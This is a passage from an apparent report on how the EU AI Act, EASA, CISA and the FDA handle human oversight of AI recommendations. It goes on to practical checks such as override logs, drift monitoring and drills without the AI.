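### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closest to writing these concerns into law. Its duties for "high-risk" systems cover many safety components used in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example. An overload alert on the grid would probably qualify, though a company might argue that a tool that only improves efficiency does not.

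Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their name, to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that can reduce it. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to explain its output. The words "where applicable" mean that Article 13 doesn't oblige a provider to attach a reason to each alert, so a system that gives only a well-documented score could comply.

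Article 14 deals with oversight. The provider has to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs, and deliver it in a form that enables the overseer to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly for systems that give recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
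- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

This law is unusual in naming a psychological tendency. Its duty to enable people to remain aware of the bias is easy to satisfy on paper. A paragraph in the manual and a training slide would arguably do that, though such warnings are probably not enough to change decisions.

Article 26, which covers deployers, may help operators more in practice. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. An employer who punishes every override would have trouble showing that the operator has authority. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. For the single compressor, six months of logs would contain about 25 real alerts, too few to draw many conclusions from, so a plant with rare faults should keep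 its logs for years.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act, as A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

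### Aviation's unfinished rules

Articles 13 and 14 apply to aircraft and air traffic systems only indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which requires aviation law to take their requirements into account. EASA is writing the details and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment.

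The proposal sorts systems by how much authority they have. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal in the aviation training press, describes the sublevels of EASA's levels. At Level 1A the AI assists people in general, and at 1B it assists their decisions. At 3A the AI decides and acts but a person can override it, and at 3B nobody can override it. A training manager quoted in the article says EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none for 3B until 2050.

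According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone regulation website 120magl, the proposed specifications cover only Levels 1 and 2. They exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. This helps operators, whose knowledge of a model's weak spots would go out of date if its behaviour changed from week to week.

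The proposal's section on human-centred design calls for what EASA calls operational explainability, meaning explanations for the person using the system rather than for its developers or investigators. EASA told Halldale that these explanations are meant to help operators understand the system's limits and "safely intervene when necessary". The agency's 2024 concept paper, on which the proposal builds, asks the applicant to choose how detailed an explanation should be based on the task, the situation and the user's expertise, to decide when it should appear, and to let the user ask for more. A pilot with half a minute and a supervisor planning tomorrow's sectors would therefore get different explanations from the same model.

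The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. EASA's Level 2, which includes automatic decisions, is hard to reconcile with that position. The association also considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical use.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It rightly suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. According to the same paper, a tool may not need qualification, the formal evidence that it works, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Suppose an airline claims this exemption for a maintenance tool because an engineer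 reviews every result, but the engineer has only eight seconds for each. The tool is then less safe than if no review had been promised, because the airline has skipped qualification in exchange for a check that the engineer has no time to do properly.

The rules are still incomplete. EASA plans a second proposal, which was due in 2026, to connect the general framework to existing rules for airworthiness, flight operations and air traffic management. At the end of May, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes. The September paper describes the first proposal and a new concept paper on Level 3, which was open for comment until 12 August, but does not mention a second proposal. Until EASA publishes one and lawmakers adopt it, controllers have no binding AI-specific right to a usable explanation.

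### Guidance for industrial control

The CISA and ASD guidance for operators of plants, dams and waterworks is the most practical of these texts and the only wholly voluntary one. It covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

The agencies distinguish AI that only makes recommendations from AI that influences control directly. For recommendations, they suggest using the plant's existing process for approving changes, so that an engineer reviews the AI's advice as she would a colleague's. For AI that updates control logic, they warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices, so they advise building in points where a person has to intervene. A safety threshold, a change in the plant's state, or a reading from a sensor the AI doesn't use could trigger the intervention. The sensor reading is the most valuable trigger for the operator because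 it gives her evidence independent of the AI's inputs.

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because the models can fabricate plausible but false answers. This warning is about making decisions, so a plant could still use a language model to summarise a shift log or phrase an alert. But if an operator acts on a fluent but false summary, the model has still influenced a safety decision.

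They are more hesitant about explanation. They encourage companies to explore interpretable models where possible and to have operators request a record of how the AI reached its output. But they note that explanation tools mainly help developers, and call it "an open question" whether the techniques would be adequate for operational technology. That is a fair summary, given the experiments on explanations so far.

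Under the guidance, companies should also compare expected false positives with the base rate of real events, as in the compressor calculation. The guidance's worked example, a fictional project to predict generator failures, is less careful. The requirements include that false alarms are rare and that alarms come with context and lead to an action. But the measures of success are a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The project could meet all three targets even if maintenance staff approved every recommendation without reading it.

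### Medicine and the time to review

In the United States, whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check it themselves. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026.

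To qualify, software must support a health professional with recommendations about a patient's care and let her independently review the basis for them, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, so a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans remains a device no matter how good its explanations are.

The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it and how it performed in validation. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant inputs and flag anything missing or unexpected. This is similar to the first line of the redesigned grid alert.

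The exemption doesn't cover time-critical use. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so the option to review it offers her no protection. An alarm that calls for treatment within minutes needs the FDA's scrutiny as a device, while software that suggests follow-up tests for next week may not. Of the four texts, this one draws the clearest consequence from a lack of time, which is that a system needs more thorough testing beforehand if the person using it can't check its output.

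The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's expectation that exempt software offer a list of options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Experiments on showing people several options have had mixed results, so they don't settle whether this change was wise.

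Because the exemption depends on what the developer intends, it has a gap that no display can fix. A company can qualify by fully explaining the basis for a recommendation and stating that clinicians shouldn't rely primarily on the recommendation, even if clinicians on a crowded ward never open the explanation.

### What the rules leave unmeasured

| | Legal force | The reason for an output | The person |
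|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers must be able to interpret the output | Competence, authority, power to override, awareness of automation bias |
| EASA proposal | Draft | Fit for the operation and its risk | A workable role, with training, override and recovery |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Interpretable models or tools where possible | Intervention points, manual skills, a way to bypass the AI |
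| FDA guidance | Advice on a binding law | A clinician can review the basis independently | Enough time for that review |

All four describe conditions under which a person could catch the machine's mistakes, but none sets a minimum share that the person must catch. In the drone experiment described earlier, people using the chat window kept only 11% of their correct judgments when the AI was wrong. They could interpret the output, get an explanation on request and freely disagree, so a company with operators like them could still meet most of what the table lists.

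Before a system goes live, the company could feasibly test a group of its own operators on past cases in a simulator, including cases where the AI is wrong, and report their reliance on right and wrong advice separately to the regulator. The FDA already does something similar outside this guidance. For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, it asks manufacturers to compare doctors' readings with and without the software.

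Regulators have reasons to hesitate before requiring the test. A good system makes few mistakes, so the test needs either many cases or an artificially high error rate, and people behave differently when they know they are being watched. A single pass mark would also be hard to justify across power grids, hospital wards and cockpits. Even without a pass mark, buyers would learn far more from a required test with published results than from a statement that a human remains in control.

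### Reading the override log

Until regulators ask for such evidence, a company has to find out whether its operators are making the decisions themselves. The cheapest source is a log of what they do with each recommendation. Useful entries include when the alert appeared, when the operator responded, which evidence the operator opened, what the operator chose and, once known, what the actual fault was. CISA and its partners also recommend that the log identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell which of them took each action.

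Comparing the AI's error rate with the override rate gives an upper limit on the share of errors that operators can catch. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and operators overrule it in 2%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override is right. If half of the approvals come within three seconds of an alert that takes fifteen seconds to read, the real share is probably lower.

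Many organisations review overrides but not acceptances, which gives a distorted picture. Suppose operators handle 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted | 880 | 80 | 960 |
| Operator overruled | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A manager who examines only the 40 overrides will find that half were mistakes, and may tell operators to trust the system more. But the operators made four times as many mistakes by accepting wrong advice. A random sample of 100 acceptances would turn up about eight of those mistakes, enough to change what the manager tells them. Operators would also have to explain acceptances as well as overrides, so they would no longer have an incentive to accept advice just to avoid explaining themselves. The reviewers should grade the operator's strategy rather than the outcome.

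### Detecting drift

A model that was accurate at installation can become less accurate as equipment ages or the process changes. This is called drift, and when faults are rare, it takes a long time to detect from outcomes. The single compressor produces about 90 alerts a month, of which four are real on average. By chance alone, a month with no real alerts would occur about once every five years, and months with two or seven would be unremarkable. If the model began to miss half of all faults, it would take many months to confirm this from the count of real alerts.

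The number of alerts gives an earlier warning. If alerts arrive independently, a normal month brings 90, give or take about 10, so a count above 120 or below 60 deserves an investigation. A low count can be as worrying as a high one, because a dead sensor triggers no alerts. In practice, alerts tend to cluster, so a plant should set these limits from its own history. It can also check whether this month's temperatures and vibrations still resemble those in the training data. A rising override rate is sometimes the first sign of trouble, because operators may sense that the system has become worse before other measures show it.

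Someone must decide beforehand what happens when a limit is crossed. CISA and its partners advise companies to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend contracts that let the operator's company switch off AI features and require vendors to tell the company when they learn that the AI can give improper advice.

### Practising without the AI

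Going back to manual control works only if the staff can still do it. Drills with the AI switched off give them practice and measure their ability. A control room could run one simulator session a month without AI support and compare detection and response times with earlier sessions. If unaided performance drops, the company will know before an outage forces staff to work without the AI.

Practice without AI on live work can worsen results. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without, so they would find adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 unaided examinations. A hospital might accept that for a small share of examinations, or it could avoid the risk to patients by having doctors assess recorded videos without AI. Doctors can't practice handling the instrument on recordings, but the skill in question is mainly spotting the growth.

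Switching the AI off trains people for an obvious outage, but not for a system that keeps running and gives wrong advice. To prepare them for that, trainers have to add a drifting sensor or a confident false diagnosis to a simulator session without announcing it, and see who notices. Airports do a version of this on live shifts by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then telling the screener at once whether she caught them. A control room shouldn't plant false recommendations in a running plant, because an operator might act on them before anyone could stop her. The simulator exercise takes an afternoon and shows what share of the planted errors the shift catches, a figure that none of the four texts requires.
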